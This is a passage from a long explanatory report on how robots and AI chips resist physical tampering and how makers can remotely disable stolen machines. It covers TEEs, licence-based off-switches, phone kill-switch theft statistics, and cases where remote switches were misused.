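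Excluding an attack openly is honest, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) still protects against someone who breaks into the robot's software. But a buyer who reads "protected by a TEE" may assume that the protection also holds if the robot is stolen. The buyer should ask which physical attacks the maker tested and which it left out.

The server attacks don't show that a robot's TEE is equally easy to break. Robots mostly use different processors, and their memory is often soldered in place, which makes it harder to reach than a server's plug-in modules. But someone who has captured a robot already has physical access to it, without having to get past the locked door that usually protects a server.

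Attestation can also fail without physical access. In November 2026, researchers published an attack called Mior on AMD's server TEE. An attacker who already controls the server's management software and firmware can use it to fake the signed report, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD planned to give server makers the last firmware fixes for Mior in December. A robot company that automatically releases keys to any machine with a valid report should therefore be able to stop trusting a type of chip at short notice.

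### What protection costs

Running a model in a TEE can slow it only slightly. In Vandenberghe and colleagues' test, the image-recognition model ran about 6% slower inside the TEE than outside it in the same special format. But the protected version took about twice as long as the ordinary program on the same processor, mostly because of the format. Neither figure includes the larger slowdown from not using the graphics chip.

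Protection against side channels takes much more computation. The best-known method is *masking*, which splits each sensitive number into random parts so that no single measurement reveals it. To hide the number 7, for example, a chip might work separately with 19 and −12, and choose a different pair next time. It must then do extra work at every stage to get the right answer without combining the parts.

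Dubey and colleagues, whom Oesch and colleagues cite, found that masking a neural network multiplied its "area-delay" by 4.7 to 5.4. Area-delay is the size of the circuit multiplied by the time it takes, so doubling the circuitry and taking two and a half times as long would multiply it by 5. In the example given earlier, a robot had 100 milliseconds for each decision and its model used 70 to 80 of them. If masking slowed the model without enlarging the circuit, the model would need about 330 to 430 milliseconds. The maker could instead pay for a much bigger chip, which would also use more of the battery.

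Dubey and colleagues worked on custom circuits for neural networks. Nobody seems to have measured the overhead for a modern robot model on an ordinary graphics chip, so the figure is only a rough guide.

A method with less overhead is to shuffle the order of the calculations, so that an attacker can't tell which measurement belongs to which weight. But researchers have recovered the shuffled order from side-channel measurements. Oesch and colleagues want designers to test each defence against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

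The smallest chips can't support many of these protections. A survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise found that masking was impractical on tiny microcontrollers but secure boot was feasible. A robot has many small chips, such as those that run its joints, and secure boot may be the most protection a maker can expect from them.

Some cheap chips are expensive to attack. The RP2350, a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, sells for about a dollar. The company invited researchers to break it in 2024 and improved the design after they succeeded. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* reported recovering a secret from the improved chip's write-once memory. The attack required physical access, damaged the chip's packaging and used about $250,000 of laboratory equipment.

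The cost of the equipment would rule out nearly every thief, but not an army or a large competitor, which might already own it. The expense would also be easier to justify if a whole fleet shared the secret.

### When someone sets off the alarm on purpose

An alarm that erases keys also gives attackers a way to disable a robot. Oesch and colleagues warn that someone who can trigger a tamper alarm may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. They add that taking a working drone out of service can do as much harm as an attack.

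If an attacker can reach a robot, it hardly matters that they can disable it by setting off its tamper sensors, since they could also do so with a hammer. The danger is greater if an attacker can set off the sensors from a distance, or if one alarm causes the maker's server to block other robots as well. An army might then find it easier to make the enemy's drones erase their keys than to shoot them down.

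False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Robots fall over, get wet and work in the cold, and any of these could look like tampering. For illustration, if a company has 10,000 robots and each has one false alarm every ten years, it will get about 1,000 false alarms a year. If each one requires a $500 service visit, the company pays $500,000 a year. It will be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive, which also makes a careful thief harder to detect.

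One remedy is for the robot to erase anything hard to replace only after it detects two different signs of tampering. If it detects only one, it could record it and ask for an inspection. But if a thief has already cut the connection, no one will receive the request. A military robot should therefore probably erase its keys sooner than a restaurant's serving robot. Oesch and colleagues say that operators also need to decide in advance what a robot may keep doing while it is offline and nobody can check it.

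### An old warning and some better results

In the classic warning about tamper resistance, *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (1996), Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn described how attackers routinely broke the smartcards that protected pay television and other services. They also showed that a processor was vulnerable even though a government signals agency had called it the most secure generally available. They concluded that trusting tamper resistance was problematic and that designers should think hard about what happens when it fails.

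Later devices have done better. In 1998 IBM's 4758, a security module for banks and others, became the first product certified at the top level of an earlier version of the FIPS standard. There seems to be no public case of anyone defeating its physical protection. But in 2001, researchers at Cambridge showed that a dishonest insider could extract bank keys through its software, without opening the case.

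Game consoles are closer to robots because millions of people have one at home and many would like to run copied games. The results vary a lot:

- **PlayStation 3.** Sony's console went on sale in 2006 and held for about four years. Researchers then found that Sony had made a mistake in signing its software, which allowed them to calculate the private signing key.
- **Nintendo Switch.** In 2018, about a year after the launch, researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of its Nvidia chip. Nintendo could fix it only in consoles it had not yet made.
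- **Xbox One.** For more than ten years after its launch in 2013, nobody publicly found a way to run copied games on Microsoft's console. In March 2026 a researcher reportedly broke the original model with fault injection.

Microsoft's designers treated the owner as a possible attacker and assumed that an attacker could tamper with anything outside the main chip. The company also let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, so hobbyists had less reason to look for flaws. A robot maker could offer a similar mode.

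The Xbox One is good evidence that a consumer product can resist tampering by its owners for most of its useful life. But Microsoft had a custom chip made and could spread the cost over tens of millions of consoles, while most robot makers sell far fewer machines and buy a standard computer. Besides stopping unapproved programs from running, which is a console maker's main aim, a robot maker may need to keep a very large model secret while the model is running.

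Armies have the strongest reasons to protect machines that might be captured, but they publish the least about how well their protections work. In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew tried to destroy the secret equipment and documents by hand but didn't finish. Automatic erasure would avoid relying on people to do this in a few minutes, and a robot has no crew to do it anyway.

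The US Defense Department has had an "anti-tamper" policy since 1999 for weapons that it exports or might lose in battle. Its stated aim is to delay an enemy who wants to copy or counter the technology. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that managers of weapons programmes had trouble applying the policy, partly because of the cost and the effect on schedules. A few years' delay can be enough if the army that lost the weapon replaces its software in the meantime. There is no public record of how long the protections last after an enemy captures a weapon.

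### Keys and code that can't be changed

Tamper resistance depends on making the first start-up code, and the key it uses to check signatures, permanent. If the maker could rewrite them, an attacker might be able to as well. But this also means the maker can't fix mistakes in them. In June 2026, *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) reported such a flaw in the start-up code of two generations of iPhone chips. Attackers need physical access to use it, which anyone holding a stolen phone has.

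Another flaw affected Caliptra, an open design for the part of a data-centre chip that starts the chain of trust. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* says the design defines security functions that the chips in a cloud provider's devices must include. In August 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) described the flaw, which was in two versions of Caliptra's permanent code. An attacker who already controlled certain other firmware on the chip could get past secure boot, and attestation would still report the approved software.

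The flaw is rated medium severity and is hard to reach, and Caliptra is for data centres, not robots. It still matters to robot makers because their servers might accept a similar report from a robot that is running different software. Many experts can examine Caliptra's open design, yet it still contained the mistake. A maker can correct permanent code in new chips, but can only try to block the attack some other way in chips already in use.

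The cryptography can also become outdated. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They say that the public is in no immediate danger and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

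Robot makers can't yet tell whether the weaknesses affect them. The new standards replace current methods for digital signatures and key agreement, which suggests that the weaknesses are in those methods. Secure boot depends on signatures, so an attacker who could forge a maker's signature would be as dangerous as one who had stolen the maker's signing key.

A maker could respond with an update that checks a second, post-quantum signature on all later updates. This would protect robots against forged updates sent from a distance. It would do less against someone who has the robot, because they can replace the contents of its storage, including the program that checks the second signature. The chip's permanent code would still accept the replacement if it had a forged signature of the old kind. If the chip has no newer signature method built in, the only complete remedy is to replace the chip.

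Some chips have room for several keys, and the maker can permanently cancel one and move to the next. This helps if someone steals a key, but not if all the keys use the same algorithm and someone breaks it. A robot that a company designs now and expects to sell for years should therefore be able to check post-quantum signatures from the first program it runs.

The new algorithms may not stay secure forever either. Design & Reuse's *A Theoretical Attack with a Practical Lesson for Chip Security*, written by employees of the chip-security company Rambus, discusses a separate result from Anthropic, a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The attack is nowhere near practical, but the article argues that chips are staying in use longer while the assumptions behind their security may not last as long. Rambus sells products that address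 this problem, but the point is reasonable, because a robot may work for ten years and AI is finding flaws faster than it did when today's chips were designed.

### What European law and ISO require

Three sets of rules will affect how well robots sold in Europe have to resist tampering, but none specifies how much time or money an attack must take.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to another device or a network, including most robots. It excludes cars, medical devices, certified aircraft and products made only for defence. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

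Makers will then have to keep stored data confidential, limit the ways into a product, and protect its programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised. They must also let users permanently delete their data, which matters when someone sells a robot second-hand. The maker's own risk assessment determines how much physical protection these duties require. Because the act refers to changes the *user* has not authorised, it seems to protect much better against a thief or a dishonest repairer than against an owner who wants to remove a safety limit.

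The act requires makers of tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers to get an outside assessment, while most robot makers will be able to assess their own products. A robot could therefore contain an independently assessed chip in a body that only the robot's maker has checked.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, is more specific about tampering. Makers must protect a machine's safety-critical software and data, and the hardware that gives access to them, from accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must record evidence of any intervention in that software or hardware, whether legitimate or not, and keep a log of each new version of its safety software for five years after it is installed.

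This is a legal requirement for tamper evidence, and it could help an owner whose robot comes back from a renter with altered limits. The log will help only if the person who altered the robot couldn't also alter the log, so the maker should keep it where the main computer can't rewrite it. The regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a danger. Its purpose is to prevent injuries, so it doesn't require a maker to stop someone from copying an AI model.

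The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements. Makers have to consider whether unauthorised access could make a robot unsafe and, if so, protect against it. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and it covers robots in industrial settings, so companies that sell household humanoids or delivery robots don't have to follow it.

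## Can a stolen robot be switched off from afar?

A maker can often switch off a stolen robot if the robot still needs something from the maker. A stop command works only if it reaches the robot, and whoever has the robot can block it. A robot that needs regular permission to keep working is harder to misuse, but it also stops working when an honest owner loses their connection. Neither kind of switch can get back an AI model that someone has already copied.

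### Stop commands and expiring permission

A *stop-signal switch* sends the robot a command to stop, which can work within seconds. The robot keeps working until it receives the command, so a network failure doesn't disrupt an honest owner's use, but whoever holds it can also defeat the switch by cutting the connection.

A *licence-based switch* stops the robot unless it keeps receiving new permission to run. It is also called a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. Someone holding the robot who cuts its connection also blocks the permission it needs to keep running.

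Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off switch is permission to run that expires, because a device's owner controls what information reaches it and can block any stop signal. They are writing about data-centre chips that rival countries might own, but the argument applies to any machine whose holder can isolate it. Stop signals are still useful because some thieves won't think to block them.

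A licence-based switch may take a while to work. If a thief keeps the robot offline, it runs until its current licence expires. If the thief leaves it online, the server keeps renewing the licence until someone reports the theft. An owner who has removed a safety limit won't report the change, so the server keeps renewing that robot's licence unless it also checks what software the robot is running.

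### A chip that asks for permission

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for a licence-based switch inside an AI chip. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works in five steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever grants permission, probably through the chip's owner.
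2. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into the circuit. If the licence is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance goes down by one with each operation the block permits.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

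The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice, because an old licence does not match the new number. The only key in the block is a public one, so there is no secret worth extracting. The allowance starts at zero every time the chip is turned on, so a holder who turns it off loses any remaining permission.

The blocks would take up little space on a chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

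Attackers usually need to find only one weakness in a computer. Here they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. But a thief who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences, and a flaw in the signature method could defeat all the blocks that use it. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence and using different methods in different blocks, including some that don't rely on cryptography. (The previous section covers how well such chips resist tampering.)

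Nobody seems to have built a remote off-switch for stolen robots. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates off-switches of this kind as technically plausible but finds no working prototypes. It cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

Simpler licensing already exists. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor. This shows chip licensing can work commercially, but Intel's customers have much less reason to attack the chip than someone with a stolen robot does.

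### What would differ in a robot

Petrie's design is meant to stop people from using 10,000 or more stolen or diverted data-centre chips. Those thieves want the chips themselves, so locking them makes the theft pointless. Someone who steals a robot may want its body, and could replace the locked computer with an ordinary one running a free model.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that their chips could one day verify how a military drone is configured, but they say it is very difficult to make sure that nobody swaps out the chip during a conflict.

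A robot maker could make the motor controllers require permission too, so that replacing the main computer would not be enough to get a stolen robot working. These controllers are much smaller chips than an H100. An H100 can easily fit an extra 400 million transistors, but a cheap motor controller probably has far fewer than that in total, so it might have room for a few blocks but not thousands. A determined holder could also replace the controllers, though that would take more work and skill for each robot.

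A robot may also restart every day, sometimes in a basement or a field, whereas a data-centre chip may run for months and has a good connection when it restarts. If the robot's allowance went back to zero each time, a farmer whose robot ran out of battery far from a signal would have to carry it back into range before using it again. The maker could have the robot store its allowance while it is off, but would then have to stop the holder from tampering with the stored value.

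### What phone locks did to theft

Phones have had remote locks for years, including Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in September 2013. The owner can lock a missing iPhone remotely, and nobody can set it up again without the owner's password. This combines a stop signal with a need for permission, so a thief who blocks the signal for a while still can't set up the phone for a new user.

In the next 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London, according to MacRumors (2015). Phone robberies in general fell by less, 16% in New York and 27% in San Francisco, according to PYMNTS's *Kill Switches Do More Than Protect Data*. Those totals include iPhones, so thefts of other phones must have fallen by even less or risen.

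According to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014), New York's attorney general said thefts of Samsung phones had risen and concluded that criminals had learned to target phones without a kill switch. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, disputed that thieves now preferred Samsung. Thefts of a brand can also rise because more people own it. Still, some thieves probably did switch to phones without a kill switch, since once immobilisers arrived, car thieves turned to cars without them.

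About 3.1 million Americans had a phone stolen in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, according to Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015). The two surveys used slightly different methods, so the actual drop may have been larger or smaller.

Activation Lock did not end the trade in stolen iPhones. London's police gave Apple details of more than 4,000 iPhones stolen in one year. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*, the lock was on in 70% of them, yet 84% later connected to Apple's network, mostly abroad. So at least 54% of the phones, or about three-quarters of the locked ones, were locked and still connected. Some may have connected only because a buyer tried and failed to set them up.

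Many of the phones evidently worked, because buyers paid high prices for them. In one smuggling case, street thieves received up to £300 per phone, and some phones sold for as much as $5,000 in China, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Three plead guilty following major Met mobile phone theft investigation*. Criminals had software that bypassed the lock and let them sell a stolen iPhone as new. Apple has since used police data to help block that software, 9to5Mac reports.

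In 2026, Apple also turned on by default a further protection that owners previously had to find and switch on. Reactivations of stolen iPhones fell by about 60%, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026). The head of London's police said that only a minority of stolen phones were coming back into use, down from most of them a few months earlier (Vibe 107.6's *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves*).

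The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) gives the number of phone thefts and robberies in London:

| Period | Offences |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 81,439 |
| 2025 | 71,867 |
| January to August 2025 | 49,136 |
| January to August 2026 | 39,793 |

Offences were already falling before Apple's changes in 2026, and police had stepped up their campaign against the gangs, so the lock explains only part of the drop.

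The Metropolitan Police say that criminals increasingly pose as trusted organisations to get passwords from the owners of stolen phones, and sometimes threaten the owners. Some dealers break stolen phones up for parts. Robot thieves could use both methods, and a robot's motors, battery and sensors may be worth a lot even if its computer never starts again.

Apple's experience shows robot makers that a lock needs maintenance. Apple's phone lock seems to have worked well at first, later failed often enough to support an international trade in stolen phones, and improved when Apple and the police shared data about which stolen phones were coming back online.

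### Tractors in Chechnya and a drone in Canada

Makers and dealers have also disabled larger machines. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly 5 million dollars that spring from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it, including combine harvesters, ended up in Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. A remote lock kept the harvesters from starting.

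The machines had been reporting their location on the way, so a stop command could presumably still reach them. A source told CNN that the thieves were looking for help to bypass the lock, and could make some money from the parts even if they couldn't bypass it. The lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters, at least for a time, but the dealership still lost them.

In May 2026 someone broke into a parked car in Nanaimo, Canada, and stole a drone with its goggles and battery pack. By the time police appealed for witnesses two days later, the maker had deactivated the drone remotely, according to Nanaimo RCMP's *Police investigating theft of scooter and drone* (2026). The police don't say how the deactivation works or whether the drone had been online since the theft. If it hadn't, the deactivation may not take effect until the drone next connects.

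Both cases show that remote deactivation is routinely used on machines that move. It's unclear how often it works, because nobody seems to publish how many stolen machines a maker tried and failed to switch off.

### How long should a licence last?

A short licence limits what a thief can do, but it also stops more robots that belong to honest owners when their connections fail. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much use each licence should allow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection.

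Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and each renews its licence every day if it can. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) In a year, 1,000 outages each cut off one robot for more than a day. They last three days on average, but ten last 35 days. Thieves also take 20 robots a year and keep them offline from the start.

| | One-day licence | Thirty-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Times an honest owner's robot stops | 1,000 | 10 |
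| Days of honest work lost | 2,000 | 50 |
| Days that thieves can use the robots | up to 20 | up to 600 |

Choosing one day instead of thirty would deny thieves up to 580 days of use, but honest owners would lose another 1,950 days of work. The shorter period would be worthwhile only if a day of use by a thief did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a lost day of work. That is unlikely for a restaurant's serving robot, but easy to believe for a robot that carries a weapon or can open a hospital's locked doors.

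A failure of the company's own server could be much worse, because it would affect every robot at once. If the server were down for two days, the whole fleet would stop under one-day licences. Under thirty-day licences, no robots would stop if they had been renewing daily, but about 670 would stop if they renewed only when their licences ran out.

Armies have good reasons to want both short and long licences. A short licence limits what an enemy can do with a captured robot, but an enemy that can jam the connection for longer than the licence lasts can stop every robot in the area without capturing any.

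A maker can vary how long each robot's licence lasts. A robot in a warehouse with a good network could have a short licence, and a robot about to spend two weeks in a mine could get a two-week licence before it leaves. Petrie also suggests sending licences by satellite, or on a storage device that someone carries to the site, if the normal connection fails.

### What "off" means for a moving machine

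A robot that is walking, lifting, driving or flying has to reach a safe position before it switches off, whereas a phone can switch off at any moment without hurting anyone.

The rescue robot Athena has an emergency stop, which is different from a theft lock. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50-kilogram tracked robot with a long arm. Its operator carries a transmitter that signals about 20 times a second whether the robot may move. If the robot receives no signal for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to its motors.

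Fabian and colleagues measured how quickly the robot's motor power responded to the transmitter, with 1,000 trials in each of five conditions. The average delay was 8 milliseconds at 12 metres in the open and 33 milliseconds through a stone wall. It was 249 milliseconds when they used only the slowest of the three radio links.

Such a short limit suits an emergency stop, because someone may be about to get hurt. It would be useless as a theft lock for a robot that has to work alone, because the transmitter reaches only about 70 metres in the open and 20 metres with obstacles.

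Cutting the power also suits Athena better than it would suit many other robots, because a low machine on tracks stays upright on level ground when its motors lose power. But the transmitter also has a separate soft-stop button that leaves the power on, so an arm can keep holding whatever it has lifted.

A theft lock doesn't need to work in a fraction of a second. The robot knows in advance when its licence will run out, so it can warn its owner and prepare:

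- A humanoid can sit or kneel before it turns off its motors.
- A robot that is lifting something can set it down first.
- A vehicle can check before each trip that its licence will last until it arrives, and if it is already on the road, it can pull over.
- A drone can land while it still has permission to fly.

After that, the robot should refuse new tasks. Its emergency stop must keep working, and so must its balance control if it is still standing.

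Petrie's design would need changes before it could be used to switch off a stolen robot from afar. A block stops an essential part of the chip when its allowance reaches zero, which is safe in a data centre but could make a walking robot fall. A maker could put the blocks in the chip that plans tasks but not in the one that controls balance, or have the robot park itself before its allowance runs out.

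Slowing the chip down wouldn't be a safe alternative. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A data-centre customer would get very slow answers. But a robot's model that normally takes 75 milliseconds to choose a movement would take 7.5 seconds, and by then the robot could have walked into someone.

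Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a chip continue with a basic set of safe activities after its licence expires. They warn that mistakes in the rules defining these activities would be hard to correct later, because nobody could force a user to install a corrected version. A robot maker would have the same difficulty, and a thief could use everything the robot can still do without a licence. If it can still walk under remote control, for example, the thief can use it to carry things. A maker should probably allow an unlicensed robot to do only what it needs to reach a safe position and stay there.

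No one seems to have published a test of a licence-based switch on a walking robot. Engineers know how to make robots sit down and vehicles pull over, but they would still have to show that a robot does this reliably when its licence expires mid-job.

### What no switch can recall

Switching off a stolen robot remotely doesn't disable copies already made of its model's weights. The permission check happens on the robot, so a thief can still run the copied model on another computer after the maker cancels the robot's licence. Similarly, Petrie and colleagues write that their own chips can no longer enforce any rules once unencrypted weights reach ordinary hardware, where users can train the weights further or combine them with other models.

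A short licence may not prevent a thief from copying the model either, because the thief can read unprotected storage without turning the robot on. The licence helps only if it also controls the key that decrypts the model, and only after it expires.

The maker can still withdraw anything the robot gets from a server, such as software updates, access to a model in the cloud, or a connection to the owner's account. Cancelling the stolen robot's credentials also protects the rest of the fleet, provided the other robots receive the cancellation. Robots that communicate directly, without a server, may keep accepting its credentials for as long as they are offline. Credentials that expire after a few days would limit this, but they raise the same question about outages as short licences.

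Switching off a stolen robot remotely does not protect data that the thief has already read. Even if the maker confirms the shutdown, the owner should change the Wi-Fi password, and the maker should replace any key that the robot shares with other robots.

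## Who should hold the switch, and what happens when it is misused?

Anyone who can remotely stop a stolen robot can also stop one that nobody has stolen. If one switch works on a whole fleet, someone who steals its password or signing key can stop every robot in the fleet. People have already misused remote switches on cars, and researchers have found hidden locks in trains. The most promising protections limit how many machines one person can stop and give owners control over the switch on their own machines. But no arrangement fully protects against both wrongful shutdowns and a switch that fails when someone needs it.

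### An ex-employee with a colleague's password

In early 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that the horns wouldn't stop. Some were stranded and lost a day's pay. They had bought the cars from Texas Auto Center, a dealership that installed devices to block the ignition when a customer fell behind on payments. Police arrested a 20-year-old former employee and charged him with breaching computer security, as Carlton (2010) reported in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*.

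The dealership had closed the man's account when it let him go, but he allegedly got in with a colleague's password. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a *Wired* report that he first looked up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and worked through it in alphabetical order.

The dealership first thought the cars had mechanical problems. The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

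With one login, the intruder could disable any number of cars without breaking any encryption or touching a car. A dealership presumably needs to disable only a few on a normal day. If the system had required a second person's approval after the first five, the intruder would have done much less damage with the same password.

### Trains that stopped after repairs

A maker can also use a lock against its own customers. For years, trains made by the Polish company Newag broke down, often after independent workshops had serviced them. One workshop, SPS, hired security experts from the group Dragon Sector to find out why. They found software that locked the trains under certain conditions, according to Woźniak's *Newag admits*.

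Some trains locked when they were in particular places, including the independent workshops, or when they had stood still for more than 21 days. One train locked on 21 November and 21 December every year and unlocked on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service that train in November 2021. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the findings trustworthy.

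Newag denies that it installed the locks and has suggested that competitors tampered with the software. But when it sued SPS and the experts for almost 6 million zlotys (about 1.4 million euros), it said the experts had not installed any modified software. The case opened in August 2024, and there seems to be no public ruling yet.

A former minister confirmed to Onet that the experts had informed the authorities in May 2023 (Notes from Poland, *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains*, 2023). The competition office opened a case that December, and prosecutors in Kraków were also investigating (Rollingstock World, *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*). In March 2024 the anti-corruption bureau began auditing a contract for 17 Newag trains (Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric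 multiple units*). By the end of 2024 there were six official investigations, two of them criminal, according to q3k's *We've not been trained for this*, a talk by members of Dragon Sector.

According to the same talk, train operators told a parliamentary group that they had paid Newag more than 20,000 euros to unlock a single train, a job that took the company ten minutes.

These locks did not need a command from outside because their conditions were already in the trains' software, so disconnecting the trains from the internet would not have prevented them. If a robot's owner can't inspect its software, they can't rule out a similar lock.

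### A vacuum that stopped at home

In 2025 the software engineer Harishankar Narayanan blocked his iLife A11 robot vacuum from sending operating data to the maker, but still let it receive updates. The vacuum stopped working a few days later, according to Polskie Radio's *Chinese robot vacuum bricked after blocking data, engineer says in privacy row* (2025). It worked at a service centre but failed again at his home.

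Narayanan concluded that "someone—or something" had sent the vacuum a kill command. He couldn't say whether the command was a deliberate punishment or came from an automatic rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to nuke smart vacuum*. This is one owner's account of one machine, so it is weak evidence of what iLife intended.

A licence-based switch could easily have the same effect by accident. The maker can't tell an owner who blocks its servers for privacy from a thief who keeps the robot offline. It can avoid this problem by keeping the permission check separate from data collection. The check needs to identify the robot, and perhaps its software, but doesn't need a map of the owner's home.

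### An emergency stop without a login

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot dog, mentioned earlier, let anyone connected to its own Wi-Fi use its emergency stop without logging in, according to *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency. Another flaw let an attacker disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. INCIBE had reported three other flaws in the same robot in October 2025, one of them critical. There is no public evidence that anyone used these flaws in an attack.

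Letting anyone use a robot's emergency stop can make sense, because a bystander may need it. But a person who presses a stop button is standing next to the machine, where others can see them, while someone who sends a stop command by radio can hide. If an army's robots accept stop commands from anyone, an enemy within range could halt them.

The Vision 60's flaw was more serious because it also let an outsider steer the robot. A maker that wants its robot to be easy to stop should keep the stop command separate from the commands that move it.

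### When the maker is in another country

Governments worry that a foreign maker, or the government it answers to, could stop many machines at once. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, tested two electric buses in a mine, where outside signals could not reach them. It found that the Chinese maker Yutong could remotely access the battery and power controls of its bus for updates and diagnostics, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. The other bus, an older one from the Dutch company VDL, couldn't receive software updates remotely.

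Ruter didn't report any sign that Yutong had misused its access to the buses. Makers commonly have such access, and any maker that can update the software that runs a machine can also send an update that stops it. A buyer who asks only whether a robot has a kill switch may therefore be told truthfully that it doesn't, even though the company could still disable it. Ruter planned to delay updates so that it could inspect them before they reached its buses. This protects against a sudden shutdown, but it also delays urgent security fixes, and an inspector may miss well-hidden code that would disable a bus.

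The United States has restricted imports instead. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the country, stopped authorising new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices". Its notice, FCC (2026), cites a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use data from these robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". The same notice bars new foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. According to the finding on inverters, foreign firms could remotely "turn off the inverters".

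The robot rule covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have sensors and a network connection, according to *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, by Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden. It excludes surgical robots and some fixed industrial ones. A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and more than 65% of the cost of its parts is domestic, so the rule can also affect American companies. The Department of War can grant exemptions but had not approved any as of August.

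The rule still lets shops sell already authorised models, owners use their robots, and federal agencies buy new ones, according to the FCC's fact sheet. Makers keep any remote access they have to those robots.

The rule also depends on where a robot comes from rather than on who can stop it. A maker seeking an exemption must disclose its owners, its suppliers and who is responsible for software updates, and present a plan for manufacturing in the United States. Allen and colleagues don't mention any test of the robot's remote controls. Barring foreign robots may reduce the risk from foreign makers, but an American maker can also have a dishonest employee or lose a key.

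### Kill switches in AI chips

China has the same worry about American technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the company's H20 chips, made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or back doors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they never should, because hackers could exploit a switch built permanently into a chip. He compared such a chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, much like the system the Texas dealership had.

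Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but the objection is still serious. Reber distinguished a built-in switch from a phone's remote lock, which the owner controls. His point about hackers applies less to designs like Petrie's, in which the chip holds no secret worth extracting. The safety of such a design depends mostly on who keeps the private key that grants permission and how they keep it.

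The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is part of this dispute. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location before they could be exported. It would also have the government study further measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, but it would not require a kill switch. The bill will lapse if the present Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

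Ansari thinks the main objection to remotely disabling AI chips is political, because many states would refuse to give another country that much power over them. A country that depends on imported robots would have the same objection, especially if its army or hospitals used them.

### Dividing the key among several holders

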